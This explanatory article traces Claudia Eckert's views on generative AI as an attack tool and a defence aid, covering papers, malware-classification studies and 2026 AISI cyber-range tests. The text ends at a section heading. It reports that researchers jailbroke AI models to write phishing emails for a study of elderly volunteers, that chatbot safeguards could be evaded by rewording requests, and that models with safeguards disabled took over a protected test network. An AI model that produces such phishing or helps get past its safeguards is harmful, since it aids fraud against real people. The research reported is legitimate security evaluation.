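# Claudia Eckert on AI as a weapon for attackers and a tool for cyber defenders

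## Claudia Eckert and her view of cyber threats before ChatGPT

Claudia Eckert is a German computer scientist who specialises in IT security. She founded the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security (AISEC) near Munich, led it until September 2026, and has been one of the two presidents of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, since July 2025. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, she has argued, mostly with colleagues, that generative AI makes cyberattacks easier to produce and more effective, and that the same technology could strengthen defence if it is trustworthy. By contrast, in 2017 she presented AI as a tool for defenders, and a survey of cyber threats she co-edited in November 2022 hardly mentions AI.

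### Career and offices

Eckert became professor of IT security at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) in 2009. According to Fraunhofer AISEC, she set it up that same year as a project group of Fraunhofer SIT, an older security institute in Darmstadt. She led SIT for more than ten years, according to the author's note to her article in the magazine *Digitale Welt*. AISEC became a separate research institution in 2011 and a full institute of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's organisation for applied research, in December 2013. Its staff of about 260 work for companies and public bodies on topics including secure chips, cloud services and machine learning for cybersecurity.

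She joined acatech in 2010 and its executive board in 2014. The board unanimously elected her president for the science side from 1 July 2025, according to TUM's *Claudia Eckert becomes President of the National Academy of Science and Engineering* (2025). The academy advises the German federal government and the state of Bavaria. Siegfried Russwurm, a former Siemens board member, has been its second president, representing industry, since 1 April 2026, according to acatech (2026).

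Sources disagree about her other posts because they date from different months. In spring 2026, acatech's *Presidents and Management Board* still listed her as executive director of AISEC and holder of the TUM chair. According to Fraunhofer's *Press/Newsroom* (2026), she left the AISEC post on 30 September 2026. Georg Sigl, a director of the institute since 2010, succeeded her, and Franziska Boenisch joined as a director on 1 October, with a chair at TUM. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Press Releases* (2026) describe this as a generational change. The institute's blog now calls Eckert its former director and refers to her TUM chair in the past tense.

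The spring list also shows her close ties to government. It includes the scientific advisory board of the National Cyber Security Council, which advises on Germany's cybersecurity policy, and the Bavarian AI Council. It also includes the supervisory boards of the Bundesdruckerei, which prints German passports, and of BWI, the IT company of the German armed forces.

### Attacks, defences and two kinds of AI

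A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Malware is software written to do harm. One kind, ransomware, locks the victim's data until the victim pays. Attackers often get malware into an organisation by phishing, sending messages that trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. In spear-phishing, they tailor the message to one person.

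Defenders use intrusion detection to monitor computers and networks for signs of an attack. The simplest systems look for patterns known from earlier attacks, so they miss new ones. In anomaly detection, a program learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it. This can catch new attacks, but it can also raise a false alarm when an employee works at an unusual hour.

Anomaly detection is an application of machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. Generative AI is a branch of machine learning that uses such patterns to produce new text, images, sound or program code. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a generative system trained on very large amounts of text. When Eckert wrote about AI before 2022, she mostly meant systems that sort and flag data, which are more obviously useful to someone guarding a network than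 to someone writing a phishing email.

### Who wrote what

Much of what carries Eckert's name is joint work. Five texts are central:

- Eckert's *Cybersicherheit beyond 2020!*, an article in the computer science journal *Informatik-Spektrum*, appeared in 2017 under her name alone.
- The 2022 acatech paper, Eckert and Ploss's *Cybersicherheit*, has two editors, Eckert and Reinhard Ploss, then an acatech president. They wrote it with two members of acatech's staff. Eckert led the project, whose group of eight included people from Infineon, Siemens Healthineers and the security firm genua.
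- The 2023 ChatGPT interview, which the institute's blog carries as Fraunhofer AISEC's *ChatGPT*, gives the answers of Eckert and Nicolas Müller, an AISEC researcher who studies the reliability of AI models. The German version came out in February 2023, and the two added a last answer in April. The answers switch between "we", "in my view" and the name of the institute without marking who is speaking.
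- The slides for a lecture of 29 January 2025, Eckert's *Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2025), are hers alone.
- The 2025 discussion paper on generative AI comes from the scientific working group of the National Cyber Security Council. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Newsletter 2 2025* (2025) names the institute, which Eckert then directed, as lead author.

Only the article and the slides can be read as Eckert's views alone. The views in the interview are equally hers and Müller's, and the two policy papers contain positions that a group could agree on.

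### AI as a defender's tool in 2017

The 2017 article starts with the factories, cars, hospitals and homes that were going online. A machine tool was fairly safe when no outsider could reach it, but once it was connected to office computers and cloud services, an intruder could stop production as well as steal a file. Eckert adds that cybercrime and espionage had become professional businesses, that attackers increasingly targeted particular organisations or people, and that such attacks got past firewalls, virus scanners and intrusion detection.

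Eckert proposed a remedy she called "cognitive security". Conventional security services react according to preset rules, for example when they check whether a user may open a file. Cognitive services would use machine learning and other AI methods to act earlier. They would detect departures from normal behaviour, search for vulnerabilities on their own, and analyse huge amounts of data to recommend what to do. Eckert modelled this on three steps of human thinking: understanding, drawing conclusions and learning. The system would, for instance, compare large amounts of malware to find out what the samples have in common, and it would keep learning from reports of new threats and incidents. The aim was to stop attackers, or at least to make their work so laborious that it was not worthwhile. Her groups at TUM and AISEC were already working on early systems of this kind.

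The article sets out a research programme and gives no figures for how many attacks such a system would catch or how often it would be wrong. Eckert did not expect it to catch everything, because nobody can rule out a successful attack on systems this complex. She therefore also asked engineers to build in what she called attack resilience by isolating critical parts, constantly checking the software for tampering and preparing for successful attacks. She has continued to use the term resilience, meaning the ability to contain an attack, keep basic functions running and recover quickly.

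The article does not suggest that attackers might also use AI, but others in Germany soon did. A 2019 white paper from Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, predicted that AI would both improve IT security and open "whole new avenues of attack", as acatech's *The race in IT security* (2019) put it. Eckert has been a member of the network's working group on IT security, but that does not make her an author of the paper.

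The scientific working group of the National Cyber Security Council was more concrete in a December 2020 paper on machine learning and security, which Fraunhofer AISEC hosts on its website. The group wrote that attackers could use machine learning to evaluate social-media profiles and send spear-phishing messages at scale. It also cited DeepLocker, a 2018 IBM demonstration in which a neural network concealed malware and the conditions that would set it off. These statements cannot be credited to Eckert personally. But the idea of AI as a weapon was familiar in the circles she worked in two years before ChatGPT, which makes it more striking that the next paper contains so little about it.

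### The 2022 acatech paper

Work on the acatech paper ran from December 2021 to November 2022. The academy dates the English edition, Eckert and Ploss's *Cybersecurity. Current Situation and Future Challenges* (2022), to 29 November. It announced the paper the next day, the same day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The paper sorts attackers roughly into four types by motive:

- Cybercriminals mostly want money.
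- State-sponsored actors serve a government's interests through espionage, sabotage, or the manipulation of elections and public opinion.
- "Access-as-a-service" companies legally sell offensive hacking services to clients, in a market that states only partly regulate.
- Hacktivists attack for political or ideological reasons. The paper gives them only a minor role by 2022, but the source it cites for this dates from 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

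Eckert and Ploss warn against taking the scheme too literally. Criminals regularly work with state-backed groups, some state-backed groups also attack for profit, and a hired company hides its client. The 2021 ransomware attack on the American operator Colonial Pipeline led to petrol shortages and panic buying. It looked like extortion, but some observers suspected a state was behind it.

The paper takes its ranking of threats from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's 2021 report listed nine categories, with ransomware first. The others included malware, email threats, attacks on suppliers, disinformation and the theft of computing power to produce cryptocurrency. The paper's German example is the district of Anhalt-Bitterfeld, where attackers stole and encrypted the administration's files. The district could no longer pay out social benefits, and the damage came to about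 two million euros. According to the paper, criminals were moving away from private people and small firms towards bigger companies and public bodies, where they could expect more money.

The national figures are less reliable. A survey by the industry association Bitkom found that the share of German companies reporting damage from cyberattacks rose from 70% in 2019 to 86% in 2021. acatech's *Germany needs an ambitious cybersecurity strategy* (2022) cites an estimate that annual losses more than doubled, from €103 billion to €223 billion. It attributes the second figure to the nearly 150,000 cybercrime offences that police recorded in 2021. That would be about €1.5 million per offence, so the figure more likely comes from the Bitkom survey, which depends on what companies say they lost.

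The paper's main criticism is that organisations do not apply protections they already know about. Criminals often settle for easy targets, such as badly configured systems, weak controls and unpatched vulnerabilities. Keeping software up to date would help a good deal. Developers have long known that they should plan for security from the first design, but they rarely do. "Zero trust" is also long known but rarely used. It requires every user and device to prove its identity before accessing company data, even from inside the company's network, and grants only the access the task requires. Small firms and municipalities often lack the money and knowledge for this, but the paper finds that federal authorities and many large companies seldom do it either. The United States, by contrast, had ordered all its federal agencies to adopt zero trust by 2024.

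Researchers who look for vulnerabilities use the same methods as attackers, and German criminal law did not distinguish between their intentions, so researchers risked prosecution. As a result, according to the paper, criminals were more likely than researchers to find a flaw, and to exploit it before anyone repaired it. Researchers also had too little data on real attacks, because victims often kept quiet for fear of embarrassment.

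None of this involves AI, which comes up only in passing later. The chapter on research includes a call for better ways to judge whether AI and machine-learning methods are trustworthy. A diagram of digital sovereignty, the freedom to choose between technologies without depending on a single supplier, lists AI among the technologies on several layers. According to the final chapter, freely available tools for making deepfakes (realistic forgeries of pictures, video or speech) worsen the problem of targeted disinformation. The chapter's proposed remedies are a simple, secure way to verify who is behind a message, better digital skills among the public, and a duty on social-media platforms to delete false reports.

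Deepfakes are made with generative AI, so the authors had noticed that people could misuse the technology. But they saw it as a danger to public opinion, and their introduction describes disinformation as a problem that cybersecurity measures can only partly address. The paper does not mention the related threat of a forged voice that talks an accountant into a bank transfer. It also leaves out the 2017 idea of cognitive security. For example, it calls for automated vulnerability tests but does not propose using AI to run them.

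The paper is a short overview for politicians, companies and citizens, written by a committee that promised more detailed studies later, so it is weak evidence that Eckert herself thought AI unimportant for security in 2022. Her own comments in acatech's announcement do not mention AI. She called the interior ministry's cybersecurity agenda "an important first step" and wanted a government-wide strategy with concrete projects to follow quickly. She also said that digital sovereignty depends on adequate cybersecurity, and that cybersecurity is a challenge for the whole of society.

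## How she thinks AI helps attackers

In February 2023, about three months after the acatech paper, Eckert and Nicolas Müller described ChatGPT as a convenient new tool for hackers and a serious threat to cybersecurity. By June 2025 she was the lead author of a paper that also considered attacks by AI agents, which use software tools to plan and carry out a series of steps. In December 2026 British testers reported that AI models had broken into a well-protected test network without human help, which required abilities that Eckert and Müller had said the technology lacked.

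### One more tool for hackers

In the 2023 ChatGPT interview on Fraunhofer AISEC's blog, Eckert and Müller called the chatbot "a further tool in the already existing toolkit for hackers". Long before ChatGPT, people with little technical knowledge could carry out cyberattacks using collections of exploits they found online, which are ready-made programs that take advantage of known vulnerabilities. ChatGPT added the ability to write new malicious code on request, though Eckert and Müller thought it was too early to judge how good that code would be.

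They also thought it could become a "virtual consultant" for attackers. An expert might ask it to explain something, write a few lines of code or suggest settings for an analysis tool, and would get a tailored answer faster than from a Google search. A beginner might ask how to carry out an attack. ChatGPT had rules against writing attack code, but users could get around them by wording their questions cleverly.

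Eckert and Müller add that experts would benefit only if they could quickly check whether an answer was correct, because ChatGPT's answers were often made up. Beginners can't check this, and Eckert and Müller don't explain in the interview how beginners would cope with false answers, even though they say ChatGPT would change the most for them.

Bayern Innovativ, the Bavarian innovation agency that first published the interview, highlights two sentences from the Fraunhofer AISEC researchers. It credits Eckert with the one about opening cyberattacks to "an even broader user base" and Müller with the one calling ChatGPT a serious threat. In the interview, the second sentence gives the view of the institute, which Eckert then directed, so she presumably shared it. The two English translations also differ. On the institute's blog, simple AI-written phishing emails and ransomware code "have already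 been detected", which suggests criminals were using them. Bayern Innovativ's version has "demonstrated", which fits better with the interviewer's remark that security experts had shown what ChatGPT could do.

Eckert and Müller believed that AI could already create and run simple waves of attacks, such as phishing campaigns. It could write the emails, hide ransomware behind a link and send the messages to selected groups of people. Phishing is a form of social engineering, in which attackers manipulate people to get past technical protections. Eckert and Müller expected AI to make such attacks more effective because its texts sound authentic.

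Eckert and Müller were more worried about the long term. Developers were using people's feedback on answers to train the models further, so better answers were easy to foresee. But the two said that a language model, though very good at completing sentences, could not combine complex background knowledge from different fields as people do. Its answers rested on statistics about words, not on human understanding, and they expected it to keep giving wrong and invented answers.

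In the answer they added in April 2023, they were more cautious and called their forecasts a snapshot of a fast-moving field. They mentioned a Microsoft Research article from March that reported first signs of artificial general intelligence, meaning a program that can understand and learn complex intellectual tasks. They left the earlier answer about the limits of language models unchanged.

### Three groups of risk in 2025

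In the discussion paper, the seven members of the National Cyber Security Council's scientific working group (Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat, 2025) divide the risks of generative AI into risks to individual users, attacks that AI generates, and attacks that people prepare with its help.

The 2023 interview is about what hackers might do with ChatGPT and hardly covers the risks to users. By 2025 many organisations had built generative AI into their own systems, and their staff could cause harm without meaning to. An employee might type company secrets into a chatbot, or copy faulty code from it into the company's software. If a model had learned from personal data, outsiders might work out that data from its answers. They could also use prompt injection, which means manipulating a model through the text it receives, or plant false material in its training data.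 The group says it will leave out deliberate manipulation of AI systems because researchers have worked on it for some time, but it includes these last two examples.

The working group considers the other two kinds of risk more important for cybersecurity as a whole. In describing attacks that AI generates, it mostly uses the German *kann* ("can") for what the technology is able to do already and *könnte* ("could") for what might follow:

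- Polymorphic malware changes its features so that security programs do not recognise it. The group writes that generative AI can already produce adaptable malware for people with no special knowledge, and that this could lead to a new generation of polymorphic viruses.
- Generative AI can use publicly available data to make deepfakes and to launch broad phishing campaigns on its own. The 2022 acatech paper had treated deepfakes only as a means of disinformation, which the group also lists here as something AI can already create and spread.
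- AI agents can search for vulnerabilities automatically, using public information and other data. The group expects new attack techniques to develop from this. A hierarchy of agents could divide up the work, with one gathering information about the target, another looking for weaknesses and another working out how to exploit them.
- Security staff have long used special software for penetration tests, in which they attack their own systems to find flaws. Attackers could connect LLMs to such software. Agents could then operate several tools at once and change their approach when something failed.

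In this list, "can" describes an ability and doesn't mean that criminals were already doing these things. The group is also not entirely consistent. After explaining that LLMs could be combined with testing tools, it writes that the combination "increases" the efficiency and effectiveness of potential attacks. Fraunhofer AISEC's *GenAI*, the institute's English summary, is less cautious still. There, the combination "enables" coordinated attacks, and hierarchies of agents are an example of what AI "can" do. Anyone who reads only the summary will think Eckert's group was more certain than it was.

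AI help in preparing attacks comes closest to the virtual consultant of 2023. A model trained to find vulnerabilities helps attackers as well as defenders. Models can also gather scattered public information about a target and turn it into a summary, a recommendation or a working program. The working group writes that this makes complex attacks easier to plan, even for people with very little technical expertise. It predicts that attackers will develop effective attacks faster, and that attacks will become drastically more frequent and more damaging.

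The clearest change since 2023 is in what Eckert says about the technology's limits. She and Müller said then that language models could not combine knowledge from different fields. Two years later, her group describes advanced models as particularly good at processing complex data from many sources, and gives this as a main reason they help attackers. The chatbots of 2023 also mostly advised a person, who then had to carry out the attack, whereas the agents of 2025 might do much of the work themselves.

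But the group thought the old limits remained. In its recommendations, it writes that models need much better reasoning before they can handle considerably more complex tasks. It also calls generative AI demonstrably limited at finding vulnerabilities by static analysis, which means examining a program's code without running it. This makes its forecast of a drastic increase in attacks harder to justify, since it expects the increase to come partly from AI that finds vulnerabilities. The paper offers little evidence either way. Its section on risks cites a single source, a list of security risks in LLM applications, and reports no experiments or actual attacks. That is normal for a short paper written for politicians, but the forecasts should be checked against other evidence.

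### How well AI-written phishing works

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California, recruited through a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails. The researchers got well-known AI models to write the phishing emails by bypassing their safety rules, then sent each volunteer one to three of them. Every email contained a unique link so the researchers could see who clicked, and anyone who did went straight to a page explaining the study.

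Twelve of the 108 people (11%) clicked on a link. The researchers sent 268 emails, so about 4.5% of the messages succeeded. The researchers describe the twelve as "compromised", but the study measured only clicks, and nobody lost money or gave away a password. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired physician, told them that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the payment.

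Emails from Meta's models did best, with 8 successes out of 91, while none of the 73 from DeepSeek and GPT worked. These numbers are too small for a reliable ranking, and the models wrote different emails.

The experiment supports the claim that AI can write phishing emails that deceive people. But Heiding and Lermen had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't confirm Eckert and Müller's prediction that AI makes phishing more effective. The true success rate might be higher than the one measured, because the volunteers knew that they were in a study on emails and received several messages within a few days, which may have made them more careful. The result for older Californians also may not apply to other groups, such as the staff of a German company.

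A direct comparison is difficult for ethical reasons, since researchers would have to send convincing, personalised attacks to real people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead had one randomly chosen group rate spear-phishing emails written by an LLM and another rate real ones, with harmless messages mixed into both sets. Such a study can show which emails look more suspicious, but not how many people would click on them.

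The low cost of AI-written phishing may matter more than its persuasiveness. Heiding and Lermen argue that a criminal can use LLMs to write thousands of different emails in many languages for almost nothing, and so get past filters that look for known texts. They also argue that a chatbot could talk with a victim for days or weeks to win their trust. They did not test either claim, but if they are right, phishing could do more damage even if the emails were no more convincing. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues had shown that LLMs could run spear-phishing campaigns, which used to take a lot of human effort.

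### An AI attack on a protected network

In 2023, Eckert and Müller thought AI could automate simple attacks such as phishing campaigns. Breaking into a company's network and taking control of it is much harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can do this on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

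AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network has separate areas for office work, administration and research, and protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and a special computer for administrators. The builders did not deliberately plant a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research area. AISI told them the goal but not how to reach it.

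Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) puts the number of successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra at twelve. Its median run took 15.4 hours, well above the five in the headline, and cost $168, as Zorz reports. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

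Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards active, for example in public use. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team or defensive AI to respond to an attack. A real team would have had hours to notice the intruder. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons.

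Zero Energy was also small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own computers, whereas most organisations use cloud services. It is hard to tell which way these differences affect the result. Many real networks contain old systems and forgotten accounts that would give an attacker an easier way in. AISI also thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

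Even with these conditions, the test shows that two limits from the 2023 interview are out of date. Automated attacks no longer have to be simple, and the models combined knowledge from different fields, namely network protocols, cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. They applied what they learned from one system to others, formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. Whether they understand any of this as a human would is a separate question, and the answer would make little difference to a company whose network they had taken over.

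Invented answers are also less of a problem for an agent than they were for someone using a chatbot. Models may well continue to make mistakes, as Eckert and Müller predicted, but an agent can test its ideas on a network and soon detect which ones fail, so an expert doesn't need to check every answer.

The result also went further than the 2025 paper because the two Astra models are general-purpose, whereas the working group had imagined agents specially trained for each part of an attack. The group's forecast about testing tools has come true outside the laboratory. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using AI-driven software first designed for security testing, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

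Eckert's claim that AI lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks has changed least since 2023, and the evidence for it is weaker. The Astra models needed no expert to guide them, which makes the claim more plausible. But AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and a beginner using the public versions would first have to get past the safeguards that the testers had switched off.

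## How she thinks AI helps defenders

Eckert's research group was training neural networks to recognise malware almost six years before ChatGPT appeared. Since 2023 she has argued mainly for using AI as an assistant that helps people check code, deal with vulnerabilities and document their security. The 2025 discussion paper also describes AI that fights off attacks without human help, but sets conditions for this that the technology did not yet meet.

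### Sorting malware with neural networks

Analysts can't examine every suspicious file by hand. VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, could receive more than a million new files in a day. Many were variants of the same malware, which attackers had altered to get past programs that look for known patterns. If software can sort a new file into a known malware family, analysts can concentrate on the files that need their attention.

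In *Deep Learning for Classification of Malware System Call Sequences* (2016), Kolosnjaji, Zarras, Eckert and colleagues used a neural network to sort malware into families. They ran the malware in a sealed-off environment and recorded its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or connect to a network. One part of the neural network detected patterns in short runs of calls, and another modelled the order in which these patterns occurred. They tested it on 4,753 samples from ten families. On average, 85.6% of the samples that the network assigned to a family belonged there (precision), and it correctly identified 89.4% of each family's members (recall).

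An older method, the support vector machine, reached 84.2% and 87.4% on the same data, so deep learning brought only a small gain. The network also never recognized one malware family, because that family behaved much like another. And since every sample was malware, the experiment couldn't show how often the network would flag a harmless program as malware.

In a second paper co-authored by Eckert, *Empowering Convolutional Networks for Malware Classification and Analysis*, Kolosnjaji, Eraisha and colleagues (2017) used a neural network to classify 22,757 programs without running them, based on their instructions and other information in the files. Precision and recall were both 93%, against 92% for a support vector machine. These averages overstate how well the network distinguished between classes, because about 85% of the programs belonged to a single class of "generic" malware. The network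 never recognised two of the 12 other malware classes.

Only 63 of the programs were harmless. In the detailed results of Kolosnjaji and colleagues, the network classed no malware as harmless, but it classed 4 of the 63 harmless programs as malware, a false-alarm rate of 6%. With so few programs, the true rate could easily be 2% or 15%. Small changes to a file can also fool detectors of this kind, as Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues noted in *Adversarial malware binaries* (2018), which Eckert also co-wrote.

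### Why false alarms limit anomaly detection

The 2017 network could only assign programs to classes it had learned, and Kolosnjaji and colleagues had not tested it on malware from an unknown family. Anomaly detection is meant for such cases, because it learns from normal activity. A program might spend several weeks recording when people log in, which computers exchange data and how much they send. It then scores each new event by how far it departs from this pattern, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

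Because attacks are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Eckert. Suppose a company's systems record 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, checking one day's alarms takes about 84 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only about 9 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

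Real detectors have this problem too. *Learning Fast and Slow* (2017), which discusses the 2016 method among others, attributes the high false-alarm rates of machine-learning malware detectors to the variety of software and of the system calls it makes. Eckert's 2017 plan for "cognitive security" gives no error rates, which matters because whether a security team can use such a system depends largely on its false-alarm rate.

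### An assistant for developers and security staff

Only one of the six questions in the 2023 interview about ChatGPT on Fraunhofer AISEC's blog is about benefits for defenders. Eckert and Müller answered that security experts could use ChatGPT to find weaknesses in software. Developers could have it analyse code and suggest improvements while they were writing a program, which would leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit. They also thought it could help train staff, but did not say how.

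By January 2025 Eckert had a fuller list. In the slides for her Munich talk, Eckert writes that AI brings enormous opportunities for cybersecurity as well as risks, and names four kinds of AI assistance:

- **Analysing software**, such as a supplier's product, to find vulnerabilities and violations of data protection.
- **Developing secure software**, with AI generating code that leaves attackers no way in.
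- **Managing vulnerabilities**, by searching a company's own products for code similar to a newly reported flaw.
- **Managing IT security**, by explaining how to configure systems safely and by writing the documentation.

She connects the last two with European Union law. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements that products with digital components must meet from 2027 to carry the CE mark. The NIS2 directive sets security requirements for companies in critical sectors. AI would therefore save companies work they have to do anyway. AISEC was already developing some tools of this kind, including LLM-based checks against published lists of known vulnerabilities.

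None of the four uses involves detecting an attack in progress, which had been central to her 2017 plan. The slides recommend standard measures against ransomware and phishing, such as backups, divided networks, two-factor authentication and staff training. The four uses give AI a more modest role than the 2017 plan did, but also a safer one, because a person can check a suspected flaw or a draft document before anyone acts on it.

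### Three areas in the 2025 discussion paper

The 2025 discussion paper covers attack detection again. The National Cyber Security Council's working group divides the opportunities into proactive defence, help with routine security tasks, and better software.

On proactive defence, the group writes that generative AI can process very large amounts of data at unprecedented speed, which lets anomaly and intrusion detection systems recognise attacks and respond in real time. AI could also predict likely routes of attack so that staff could strengthen defences there in advance, though the group says nobody was using it this way yet. In the most ambitious version, AI detects an attack and starts countermeasures without human intervention.

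The group does not discuss false alarms, and processing data faster does not by itself reduce them. In the example above, a system that automatically blocked whatever it flagged would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate events a day.

Using AI for routine tasks, such as searching log files (records of what happened on a computer) for suspicious behaviour, could ease the shortage of security specialists. Generative AI could also help identify, track and repair vulnerabilities, and continuously test whether an organisation complies with the law.

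An LLM that reads log files might help with the false alarms. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that it correctly classifies 95% of the real alarms and 95% of the false ones among the 1,009. Staff would then have about 59 alarms to check, and roughly one in seven would be real. But the model would also discard a real alarm about every two days. Whether using it is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed attack does and how many real alarms tired staff would have overlooked among the thousand.

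The group argues that attackers' AI tools build on publicly known flaws, so a company that fixes these flaws could block large classes of automated attacks in advance. This is sensible advice against most criminals, but it offers less protection against models like the two that in 2026 took over AISI's Zero Energy network, whose builders had not deliberately planted a way in.

The third area, better software, extends the code checking of 2023. Companies often receive programs only in a form that computers can run but people can't easily read, so they can't tell whether a supplier's product contains known flaws or hidden malware. AI could partly automate the analysis of such programs by looking for similarities to documented flaws. It could also suggest safer designs before a program is finished and, combined with conventional analysis, find vulnerabilities that older methods miss. This last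 use is less certain, because the group itself remarked that generative AI was still of limited use in static analysis.

A study by Google, TUM and Fraunhofer AISEC provides some evidence for a related use. According to the institute, the study found that LLMs can detect where a program's source code processes personal data, accurately enough to support human reviewers. This fits the data-protection checks in Eckert's talk, although in the study's conclusion people still do the reviewing.

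### Conditions and remedies

The group says that when a system responds automatically, people must be able to trace why it acted, and its decisions must rest on data that someone has selected and checked for quality. The group adds that AI was not yet good enough at telling causes from correlations, and that this needed basic research.

Suppose a server starts sending out unusual amounts of data just after an employee logs in from abroad. The login may be part of an attack, or a scheduled backup may have started at the same moment. A system that detects only that the two events coincided might lock out the employee and fail to stop a real intruder.

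This caveat weakens the group's earlier claim that AI tools can identify the chain of causes behind an attack and point to the vulnerability responsible, which would allow a faster and more precise response. If AI is still poor at recognising causes, the tools can at best suggest explanations for someone to check.

Even an assistant that takes no action on its own can be dangerous. According to the working group, someone could manipulate it into recommending unsafe settings, or it could invent them itself. Attackers might also obtain the results of its security scans, which would show them where to look for weaknesses. The group therefore insists on trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is robust, protective of privacy, transparent, traceable and non-discriminatory. It writes that without these qualities, the supposed opportunities become additional risks.

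Two of its five recommendations to politicians address this. Recommendation 2 is to invest in trustworthy generative AI made specifically for cybersecurity, because most of the tools it describes still need research and development. These would include assistants for security staff and reliable automatic analysis of large software packages. The group also wants Germany to depend less on outside suppliers and to control such systems itself.

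In Recommendation 3, the group calls for new tests and certificates. An ordinary certificate describes a product at one point in time, but generative AI systems change quickly, so the group wants automated tests that keep the evidence up to date. It also wants testers to attack AI systems to find out whether someone could manipulate them. For critical components, the group recommends formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has a certain property. It acknowledges that these methods are hard to automate and to apply to large systems. A proof would also cover only the stated property, and "gives good security advice" is difficult to state mathematically.

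AISEC leads AIgenCY, a research project on some of these problems, with the security research centre CISPA and two Berlin universities as partners. The German AI company Aleph Alpha cooperates with them. In Fraunhofer AISEC's *Generative AI in cyberspace*, Eckert says the federal research ministry is providing five million euros over three years. The partners planned a laboratory to test attacks and protective measures under realistic conditions. Their topics include AI-written malware, automated social engineering, anomaly detection and ways to explain a model's decisions. They also want to develop watermarks that show where data came from. The project description reports no results, so it does not yet show whether her remedies work.

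### Wrong answers in 2026

Eckert and Müller's forecast that chatbots would keep giving wrong answers is easier to test. The 2025 paper, like the interview, attributes these errors to the statistical way language models work. It adds that false or absurd answers, known as hallucinations, occur when a model has no reliable data to draw on. According to the working group, connecting the model to a database of checked information reduces hallucination considerably but does not eliminate it.

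The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that tests models on difficult factual questions and penalises guessing. Its "hallucination rate" shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined to answer. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* explains that the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer the other 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, although only 20% of its responses were wrong.

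A model can therefore answer many questions correctly and still have a high hallucination rate. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score in November 2025, when only four of 40 models scored above zero, but its hallucination rate was 88%.

The rates have since fallen sharply for some models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, compared with 92% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest rates it measured in late 2026 were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In April the lowest rate was 17%, on an earlier version of the test.

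Eckert and Müller were right that wrong answers would persist, but their frequency now depends heavily on the model. The gap between 4% and 51% also suggests that developers can do a lot to make a model decline questions it can't answer correctly. A low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly, however, since it could get that rate by declining most difficult ones.

These figures come from factual questions, not security work. In security work, the harm from a mistake depends on whether anyone can catch it. Artificial Analysis draws a similar distinction between facts, which a model should never make up, and code, where even attempts that might fail can be useful. A developer can test a suggested repair before installing it, but if an assistant wrongly reports that a log file contains nothing suspicious, the security team may have no reason to look again.

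## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The boldest claim in the 2025 discussion paper is that AI could eventually make cyberattacks unprofitable. By late 2026, AI had made many attacks cheaper and was finding software flaws faster than many developers repaired them. But British authorities still thought good ordinary security would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks they had seen.

### When an attack pays

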